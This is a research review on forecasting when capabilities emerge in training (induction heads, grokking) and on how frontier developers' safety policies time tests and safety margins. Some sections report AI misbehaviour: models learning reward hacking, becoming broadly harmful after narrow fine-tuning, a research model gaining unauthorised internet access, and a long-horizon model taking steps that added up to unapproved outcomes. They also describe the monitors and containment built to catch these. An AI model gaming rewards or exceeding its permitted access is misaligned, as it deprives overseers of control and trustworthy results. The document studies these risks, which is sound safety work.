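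The forecasts are less impressive than they sound. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, copying appeared between the public checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so the emergence times that Dong predicted to within 5% are themselves estimates, and the true times could be a third earlier or later. Other reasonable thresholds and ways of interpolating gave median errors between 4.4% and 13%. All the Pythia models also share a batch size and a context length, which largely determine when induction heads form, so someone who guessed the same step for every model might have done nearly as well. Step 512 is only 0.36% of the way through a Pythia run, but copying is in place fewer than 500 steps later.

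Dong's evidence that circuits are all-or-nothing is stronger. Disabling one necessary part left a median of 17% of a skill across 32 combinations of skill, model size and checkpoint, while disabling a random other head left all of it. In small transformers, a five-part circuit that lacked three parts took about as long to finish as a three-part circuit that lacked all three. The amount of relevant data also mattered. When Dong mixed repeated passages into the training text of a 70-million-parameter model, copying formed in none of the 12 runs where these passages made up 26% or less of the mixture, but in four of the five runs at 28%. A developer who changed the data after an alarm might therefore prevent the skill from forming.

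But the theory also implies that some skills are very hard to forecast. When Dong trained 60 seeds on an easy circuit, they all finished at nearly the same time. On the hardest circuits, the waiting times came close to an exponential distribution, in which knowing how long a run has already waited doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The middle 90% of that distribution runs from about 5% of the average to three times the average, so even a tester who knew the average exactly could predict only very roughly how long one run would take.

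This seems to contradict the steady progress that Barak and colleagues found. Dong argues that progress is steady when each training update carries a clear enough signal about the right solution, but that success depends on a lucky attempt when random variation between batches obscures that signal. Nobody has shown which pattern would apply to a complex skill in a frontier model, and the answer largely determines how much a precursor could reveal.

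Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, are more pessimistic about early signs. They analysed a network with a single attention head that has to output the previous token at each position in a random sequence. Their theory describes two competing attention patterns, one that spreads attention evenly and one that attends to the previous token. As the amount of training data grows, both patterns remain stable until the second becomes the better one and the network jumps to it. With 25-token sequences, the jump happened at about 300 training sequences, and the loss dropped suddenly. They write that there is "no precursor signal" and that the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

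The result depends on softmax, the usual formula that makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. With linear attention, a simpler formula without that constraint, the network first learned to attend to everything equally and then gradually shifted towards the previous token, so a tester could have followed its progress.

The Pythia forecasts are compatible with this work, although Dong calls them a direct counterexample to it. Lavie and colleagues studied the previous-token head, which is the precursor in Howe's and Dong's forecasts. That head could form without warning and still give warning of the induction head that depends on it. Lavie and colleagues say the natural next step is to study a two-layer network, in which one head feeds the other.

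Their horizontal axis is also the amount of data, with a separately trained network at each point, rather than the progress of a single run. A sudden jump from one network to the next doesn't rule out gradual change during training, and Gopalani and Hu did see attention shift gradually in a one-layer transformer while the loss was flat. Lavie and colleagues also derived a formula for where the jump occurs, in which the data required grows roughly as *L* ln²(*L*) for sequences of *L* tokens, and their experiments matched it. A tester who knew the training recipe and the theory could therefore have predicted the jump, even though the network's behaviour showed no sign of it beforehand.

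Their analysis does suggest a limit on how early any chain of precursors can give warning. If the first part of a mechanism appears suddenly, no internal signal can give warning before then, so the lead time can't be longer than the gap between the first part and the last.

### Warnings of unwanted behaviour

A few researchers have looked for early signs of behaviour that, unlike copying, worries developers. One example is reward hacking, in which a model learns during reinforcement learning to get a high score without doing the task properly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe for it that uses a fixed set of answers which earn a high automatic score but fail the real task. Checkpoints that cheated in fewer than 5% of attempts but scored high on the probe had a cheating rate of 37% twenty training steps later. Those that already cheated in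 15% to 30% of attempts but scored low on the probe reached only 25%, so a tester who looked only at current behaviour would have misjudged which group would go on to cheat more.

A similar attempt shows that a monitor can be accurate without giving early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Its false-positive rate was only 2%. But among 24 runs in which both the measured and the predicted rate of harmful answers crossed 6%, the alarm came before the measured crossing in four, after it in four, and at the same checkpoint in the other 16, so the median lead was zero steps. Such a monitor could replace a slower test of the current checkpoint, but it doesn't predict how later checkpoints will behave.

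Forecasts made before a run starts can't use that run's precursors. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before reinforcement learning begins, the step at which half of a model's attempts will be reward hacks. The starting model alone doesn't provide enough information, because a model that rarely cheats at first may discover a trick and then use it more and more. Changing the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of attempts per task also changed how the cheating developed, even with the same starting model. SimHack therefore learns how cheating typically develops from other runs, which usually take less compute, so its forecasts depend on how closely one run resembles another.

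### Capabilities without a known precursor

Researchers had worked out the mechanism of induction heads years before Howe used them for forecasts. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model learns to find a flaw in a browser or plan a laboratory procedure, and a tester can't watch for the first part of a mechanism without knowing what the parts are. Howe names the lack of such an account as the first obstacle to using the method on frontier models.

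Dong offers a partly automatic way to find them. The method disables a model's attention heads one at a time, just after a skill has appeared, to see which are necessary, then searches earlier checkpoints to find which of those heads formed first. It recovered the known circuits in 10 of 11 cases. The heads have to be tested soon after the skill appears because models later develop spare copies of the same mechanism. By the end of training, disabling any single head in the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models no longer destroyed copying. A developer using the method would have to save many checkpoints around the time a skill appeared.

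The method also requires a model that already has the skill. It might help a developer forecast when a second model will gain a dangerous capability, but for the first model the precursor would have to come from theory or from a simpler, related skill. Simpler skills can be misleading precursors. Dong tested whether Pythia models could work out how to label a new item from a few examples in the prompt. The 410-million-parameter model learned to do this at about step 3,900 and the 160-million one at about step 12,400, both well after induction heads had formed. The 70-million one never learned it in 143,000 steps. A tester using induction heads as the precursor would have had a few thousand steps of warning in the first model, more than 11,000 in the second and a false alarm in the third.

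A frontier developer also has only one run, and no blocked runs to compare it with. In the trap language, only the blocked runs showed that the alarm was useless. If Howe had trained only models that could learn to copy, each alarm would have come before the skill and looked like a success.

Howe suggests that developers build these comparisons deliberately. They would train some models without the data that a skill depends on, or with a design that can't support it, and include cases where the precursor is useful for something else. They would also train ordinary models with different seeds to measure the ratio between alarm and emergence. They would fix the rule before using it and test it again after any recipe change that might alter the pace of learning. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical of these steps. The alarm should combine a signal from inside the model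 with a slight change in behaviour, and testers would have to record both often enough to catch the warning in time.

This would be cheap for a skill that small models can learn. Howe's experiments all ran on a single consumer graphics card. But if a capability appears only in the largest models, a small blocked run can't show what a false alarm looks like, because the small model wouldn't have learned the skill anyway. A full-size blocked run would cost about as much as the real one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are more promising places to start, since a developer can repeat these stages from one pretrained model, with and without the relevant tasks, for much less than a new pretraining run costs.

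## The view that regular tests with a safety margin are enough

The first safety policies for AI developers called for frequent tests, with a warning threshold set well below the dangerous level. They didn't assume that developers could predict when a dangerous capability would appear. A model would cross the threshold while it was still safe, which would give the developer time to strengthen safeguards or stop training.

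If regular tests with a safety margin work, differences between seeds hardly matter. The tests trigger a warning earlier in runs that gain a skill earlier, so nobody needs to predict when a run will gain it.

But elicitation has to be good enough that a low score means a weak model. The model's ability also must not rise from the alarm level to the dangerous level between tests. To rule that out, a developer needs an upper limit on how much a model can improve in one interval. Setting this limit still requires some knowledge of the future, though much less than predicting the date a capability will emerge.

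### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for tests each time effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The alarm was meant to go off while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because this sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that narrowly avoided the alarm at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next, by a factor of 1.5. If the alarm went off before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

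Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. It kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three months with six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold buffer. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change its results. Those estimates are forecasts, which the policy was originally meant to do without.

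Two smaller updates in 2025 did not change the schedule, but version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, as well as internal models that Anthropic thinks could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy is included automatically. The report may describe the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication.

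Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when the model gains the ability or staff begin to use it.

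These deadlines apply to publishing, not testing, and version 3.4 no longer ties tests to a fourfold rise in compute. Anthropic does test several snapshots during training, but it now uses judgement to set the interval between tests, so an outsider can't calculate how much a model might improve from one test to the next.

### Choosing the size of the margin

Anthropic had trouble with the buffer before dropping it. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, included in the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company said that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Staff had relied on observations and rough predictions instead, because the company's techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". Anthropic considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but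 said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The difficulty is that the buffer is an amount of compute, while the alarm has to be a score on a test. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at half of a set of hacking tasks, so that its odds of success are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the odds rise in proportion to effective compute raised to some power *k*. A model with a sixth of the compute then has a success rate of

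1 / (1 + 6ᵏ).

The alarm should be set at 14% if *k* is 1, but at just under 0.5% if *k* is 3. At that lower rate, a model would more often than not score zero on a test of 100 questions. If a tester assumed that *k* was 1 and set the alarm at 14%, but *k* was really 3, the buffer would be only 1.8 instead of 6. With tests at every fourfold rise in compute, a model could then stay below the alarm at one test and be well past the dangerous level by the next.

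Nobody can measure *k* directly near a dangerous level that no model has reached, so testers have to extrapolate from weaker models. The forecasting problems described earlier therefore also affect the choice of alarm level. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many abilities that seem to jump rise steadily on a finer measure, which gives some support to Anthropic's assumption of smooth improvement. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, success on five tasks rose faster than a line fitted to the smaller models' results. A buffer based on such a line would be smaller than intended.

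A capability that improves smoothly with scale also may not improve smoothly within a single run. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy rose gradually with model size while individual runs split into two groups. A safety margin based on the average would suit neither group. Developers have reason to hope that dangerous capabilities will emerge more gradually, because many combine a large number of skills and a model may show partial success first.

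Testers can base a good alarm on that partial success. In the Firefox test, Claude Opus 5 gained control of a processor register far more often than it completed a full exploit. Someone worried about full exploits could set an alarm on register control, which the model mastered first. This works without a formula for how ability grows with compute, but only if the easier skill appears more than one testing interval before the harder one. Results from past models can't guarantee that gap for a run with a new seed and a new recipe.

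### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers chose different intervals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists the timing and frequency of tests as a common element of company policies, but the companies never agreed on a single interval. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

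| Policy | Trigger based on compute | Other triggers | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Every fourfold rise | Every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| OpenAI, first version (2023) | Every twofold rise | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No fixed size |
| Google DeepMind, first version (2024) | Every sixfold rise | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate" buffer, no fixed size |
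| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | Every fourfold rise | Six months of accumulated improvements | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | None | Planned releases and substantial gains in capability | Warning scores set in advance |
| Google DeepMind, later versions (2025) | None | Regular tests, more often if progress speeds up | An "alert threshold" below the critical level |
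| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus separate analyses | No fixed size |

All the compute figures are for effective compute. A sixfold rise is about 2.6 doublings, so under the first versions OpenAI would have run two or three tests for each one by Google DeepMind. By 2026, all three companies had dropped the fixed multiples.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold follows the original logic most closely. It marks the score at which a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests, so in principle a longer interval between tests requires a lower threshold. The company can lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up and the buffer no longer seems adequate. But it still has to judge how much a model could gain before the next round, which Anthropic found it couldn't predict with confidence.

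OpenAI's 2025 version has two levels of testing. Automated tests can run on many models, and a score above a preset level leads to a slower, more detailed investigation. An internal agent that substantially advances the frontier needs testing even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A model with no obvious advance may not trigger this requirement, though, and a developer can't always recognise an advance without testing for it.

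OpenAI began revising the framework after the events of August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision to evidence that the unreleased Astra model was close to the Critical cyber threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

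OpenAI's newer safeguards rely less on testing at intervals. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI doesn't think the methods are that rigorous yet.

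OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. A model needs one review before staff can use it and another before the public can. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now takes place offline. A central system can stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reports.

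In its August account, OpenAI describes how it monitors its models between reviews. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

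Containment and monitoring make the exact date of a new capability less important, because a model that becomes dangerous between tests should have fewer ways to do damage. But they don't replace capability tests. A monitor can detect an attempted break-in, but it has much less to detect when a model could break into a system and hasn't tried. Containment also has to hold against whatever the model has learned since the last test.

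### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to writing this approach into its rules. Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to fully assess the most serious risks before a model goes on the market and to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout the model's life.

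Signatories choose the trigger points for the lighter tests and have to justify them. A trigger can be a length of time, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. It can also be a change in who has access to the model, how much compute it may use to answer, or which tools it has. These changes matter because a model can become more capable in practice without any change to its weights.

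The Code also requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, though they may give a range or a probability distribution instead of a date. The Code therefore uses forecasts and margins together, and a wide spread between runs would be a reason to give a wide range.

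Signatories generally update their report to the regulator at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip an update in some cases, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves most of the timing to developers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how they check their risk assessments before they release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

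New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Neither state sets an interval for testing checkpoints during training. The reporting deadlines start only after something has gone wrong, so they can't serve as a safety margin.

### Compute or the calendar

Raw compute has become a poor guide to a model's ability, although it seems a natural basis for a test schedule because developers can plan it in advance and a large training run can make a model much stronger in a few weeks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

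IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models. SB 53 uses that figure to define a frontier model. Anthropic called the threshold a starting point when it supported the law, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵, which would cover more of its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on specific legal compute thresholds.

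Effective compute was meant to solve this problem by counting better algorithms as extra computation. But developers have to estimate it from something they can measure, and the most predictable measure, pretraining loss, doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes this objection when discussing a related proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

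Published figures show how much a test trigger based on loss could miss. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a wider gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. If OpenAI had tested only when loss fell by a set amount, it could have missed the gain in capability from GPT-4o to o3.

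Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

Developers can also manipulate loss, or change it by accident. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but a change in the training objective or in how the software divides text into tokens could be harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues still favour limits on loss as one part of a system for slowing AI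 development, because an incomplete measure can be useful alongside others.

Testing at regular intervals catches gains from any source, including reinforcement learning, new tools and better prompting, but progress doesn't keep a constant pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, six months bring as much improvement in loss as about three and a half years did before. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

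Figures in a footnote to Anthropic's current policy allow a similar calculation in effective compute. The footnote's example of normal progress is a threefold annual rise in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold rise in total. At twice that pace, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year. Over a six-month testing interval, it would rise threefold at the normal pace and ninefold at the doubled pace, and the ninefold rise would exceed the sixfold buffer of 2023. Testing after each fourfold rise instead would mean a test about every seven and a half months at the normal pace and every four months at the doubled pace.

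The original rule, which triggered a test after a set amount of compute or time, whichever came first, therefore had advantages that neither trigger has alone. However, the compute trigger largely missed reinforcement learning. Testers can address this by running light automated tests almost continuously and using the scores to decide when a fuller test is due. The EU's lighter tests and OpenAI's automated ones both allow for this. A skill that the light tests don't cover could still emerge unnoticed, so it remains useful to set a fixed date for the fuller test.

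### Long gaps and internal use

Critics worry most about what happens before release. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test just before release can come too late, because a company may already have used the model privately for months. A model that automates research can also affect the pace of progress, and perhaps the safety of the successor it helps to train, before any outsider knows the model exists.

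Under Anthropic's current rules, a model could enter internal use just after the period that one Risk Report covers and not be covered until the next report months later, unless Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to explain its decision to use the model internally in that next report, but by then staff may have used it for some time.

The reply is that a shorter interval isn't automatically safer. In the 2024 review, Anthropic reported that its most recent tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that the delay let staff improve their elicitation. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A rushed test that misses half of a model's ability can use up the safety margin, just as a long wait can. Frequent light tests between occasional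 thorough ones make this less of a problem, but they take compute and staff time, and the light tests may have weak elicitation.

Even good tests can miss a problem that appears only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI explains that each of the model's steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company then built new tests from these incidents.

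Both critics and defenders of this view can cite this case. The tests gave no warning, and running them more often wouldn't have helped, because they didn't measure the behaviour that mattered. But the company had limited the model's use, noticed the failures and stopped before a wider release. Gradual access worked as a second safety margin, though it exposed the company's own systems to the model first.

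An alarm is also useful only if the developer acts on it. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have paused training until the safeguards were ready. It now says it can't commit to following its full safety recommendations alone, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and says it may pause in others. But a developer in a close race may not use the extra time a safety margin provides.

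In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a company filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It made this judgment "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

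The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a model and the other a trend. Anthropic's definition lets the company count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Acting on a forecast may be the more cautious choice for a danger that could speed up its own arrival, even though the forecast could be wrong. The alarm then also depends on the kind of prediction that regular testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

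Outsiders can check little of that judgement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans that would partly remedy this by having outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

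The Responsible Scaling Policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the automated-research threshold. This requirement depends on a particular model having crossed the threshold, so a determination about future models might not trigger it.

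## Do long delays before generalisation occur in large models?

Grokking seems to undermine regular testing. Power and colleagues' network solved new equations only after close to a million training steps, long after it had memorised its training examples. A tester could have recorded hundreds of results that showed no sign of this ability until accuracy suddenly rose.

Clean tests are weak evidence about a model's later behaviour when nobody knows how long the delay will last. Suppose a tester knows only that the delay is between 100 and 100,000 steps, with each tenfold range equally likely. If a model hasn't generalised after 10,000 steps, the chance that it does so in the next 100 is only 0.4%, so a test at the end of those 100 steps will very probably be clean too. But the chance that it generalises by step 20,000 is 30%, and it is certain to do so by step 100,000. This matters less if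 developers can work out the delay from the training recipe, and less still if large language models rarely memorise first and generalise much later.

### Why a network generalises so late

A network can fit its training examples by storing each answer separately or by learning a rule that produces all of them. *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) describes grokking as a competition between these two solutions. The network learns to store answers quickly, but this requires larger weights, and more of them as the number of examples grows. The rule takes longer to learn, but the same smaller weights work for any number of examples.

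Once the network has memorised all its training examples, its training errors are close to zero and barely change the weights. Weight decay still shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The rule gives the same answers as memorisation with smaller weights, so weight decay slowly favours the rule over the stored answers. The score on new cases rises only late in this process.

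In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay to the overall size of the network's weights. Training loss is low at any size above some minimum, but the loss on new cases is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can memorise the training data at once, but its weights then have to shrink a long way before it generalises. They used this idea to produce grokking on tasks other than arithmetic.

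The delay depends partly on an arbitrary choice, the size of the starting weights. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) multiplied the starting weights of small networks by various factors and kept the data and architecture the same. As the factor rose, training changed smoothly from steady learning to grokking, and networks that learned either way ended up with the same features. In one task, classifying snapshots of a simple model of a magnet, grokking began only when the starting weights were about three times their normal size. They also found no sign of internal progress before the jump in that task, so a precursor may not always exist.

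The best evidence that weight decay drives the process comes from experiments that interrupt it. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic until they had memorised the examples, then either switched off weight decay or froze the overall size of the weights. None of these six runs generalised, while all three runs without either change did.

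The weights have to change direction as well as shrink. In the interrupted runs they turned by only about 12°, compared with about 47° when the successful runs generalised. In their study of spectral entropy, Truong and colleagues delayed generalisation by keeping the network's activity spread out, and this still worked when they made the size of the weights change as it normally would. Generalisation came about 8,300 steps later than normal, and two of the 30 seeds hadn't generalised after 50,000 steps.

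### Predicting the delay from the recipe

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of settings, using one seed for each. Training broke down in 28 runs. Of the other 356, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. The delay between 99% accuracy on the training examples and 95% on new ones ranged from 100 to more than 100,000 steps. Over the runs that generalised, the step *T* at which they did so roughly followed

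*T* ∝ *H*⁻⁰·²⁷ × *D*⁻²·⁰⁴ × η⁻⁰·⁵⁰ × λ⁻⁰·⁶⁴,

where *H* is the width of the network and *D* is the share of all possible sums that it trains on.

The amount of data has the largest effect. Doubling *D* divides *T* by 2²·⁰⁴, or about 4.1, so a network that needs 20,000 steps when trained on 30% of the sums should need about 4,900 with 60%. Doubling the weight decay divides *T* by about 1.6, and doubling the width by only 1.2. For settings left out of the fit, a version of the formula with extra terms was typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and by at least 2.5 in the worst tenth of cases. These predictions are imprecise, but they narrow the delay down far more than the thousandfold range known without them.

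Truong and colleagues predicted the delay from the size of the weights. If *V* is the sum of the squared weights, their law is

delay ≈ ln(*V*ₘ / *V*\*) / (2κηλ),

where *V*ₘ is the value when the network has memorised its examples and *V*\* is the value at which it generalises. The constant κ, about 0.25 in their one-layer transformers, corrects for the optimiser, the method that turns errors into weight changes. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1, *V*ₘ of about 11,900 and *V*\* of 2,501, the predicted delay is about 3,100 steps.

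They measured κ and *V*\* at one combination of settings, then predicted the delays in 26 runs at other settings, which differed by a factor of up to 41. The average error was 17.7%. Delays vary by about 20% between seeds, so no forecast from the recipe alone could have done much better. The law transferred less well to other versions of the task, and the average error was 67% for sums modulo 53.

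Kataria also repeated ten of the combinations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of *T* was 8% of the mean in the median case. The paper's text gives a maximum of 18%, near the boundary between settings that do and don't produce generalisation, but its table lists 68% for one combination. The runs in that combination generalised after only 350 steps on average, and one of the five never generalised. Changing the recipe can therefore change the delay a thousandfold, while changing the seed usually changes it by a few per cent. This strongly supports the view that the recipe determines when a skill appears in networks that reliably grok.

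Chance matters much more near the boundary. With a weight decay of 1 or more, almost all of Kataria's networks generalised, but at 0.1 fewer than 60% did. If a run is on course to generalise around the last step of training, a small difference in pace can determine whether the finished model has the skill.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, examined this in a transformer with only 11,856 parameters. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the choice and order of the training examples. For addition modulo 10, 20% of seeds generalised without weight decay, 27% with a decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1. In one set of ten runs that all generalised, the jump to generalisation came anywhere from about epoch 320 to epoch 760 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). This spread is much wider than Kataria's 8%, perhaps because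 there are only 100 possible sums.

Rounding errors could change the outcome too. Ootani trained each of 300 seeds twice, once on one processor thread and once on four. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. The result changed between success and failure for 49 seeds, but the total number of successes was similar, at 74 on one thread and 81 on four. A developer could have estimated the share of successful runs quite well without being able to predict whether a particular run would succeed.

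Three results from Ootani's early runs turned out to be wrong. Using more threads seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics card seemed to cut it to 45%. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared the same seeds under both conditions. The third result was that the model couldn't learn a harder sum, (*a* × *b* + *c* × *d*) modulo 10. Ootani calls this a seed confound as well, but all ten seeds had failed when the training data covered about 8% of the possible cases, and the model learned the sum once coverage rose to 40%. Repeating the run with new seeds wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because the training data covered too few cases.

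This matters for developers who add specialised data late in training. If Kataria's exponent held for such data, which nobody has shown, four times as many relevant examples would make a skill appear about 17 times sooner. Tests that found no sign of the skill under the old recipe would then be weak evidence about the new one.

### Model size and the amount of data

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, investigated why some models generalise late and others at once. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the possible cases of division modulo a prime number. Separately, they measured how fast each size could memorise random answers, which follow no rule.

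Small models that could learn the task showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store all the training answers. A consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. Larger models memorised a given dataset faster, which suggests that grokking could become more common as models grow.

More data has the opposite effect, because it takes longer to memorise. From their fits, Song and Ye predicted that for primes above about 168, no size of model would grok with every seed. They still found five cases where every seed grokked across the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The largest of these training sets had only about 19,700 examples.

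Language models are trained on far more text than they could store. Song and Ye's transformers could hold about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that capacity, a language model with a billion parameters would hold about 785 million bits. If it read 20 billion tokens, and general knowledge of language left three bits of each token unexplained, storing the text would take 60 billion bits, about 76 times what the model could hold. It couldn't memorise everything first and generalise afterwards, as the arithmetic networks do. It could still memorise a small part of the text, such as passages that occur many times.

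### Looking for grokking in language models

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the same pattern in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its pretraining run. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed near its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on maths, code, common sense and chemistry.

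Li and colleagues found that the model went from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of texts, which they call "local grokking". Scores on related test questions rose after the loss on a group had stabilised. In maths and code, the model had to memorise many more texts than in the other subjects before scores rose. The delay tended to be longer for groups that the model memorised later.

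The evidence is weaker than the name suggests. OLMoE saw most of its text only about once, so it could have a low loss on a passage it hadn't yet read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't memorisation by repetition and might count as generalisation in earlier work. They also grouped the test questions by the first checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly. Any group chosen this way shows a jump at that checkpoint, even if the model as a whole improves steadily. They paired texts with questions by similarity of wording, which doesn't show that learning one led to learning the other. The checkpoints were roughly 120,000 steps apart, so the study couldn't detect short delays or measure long ones precisely.

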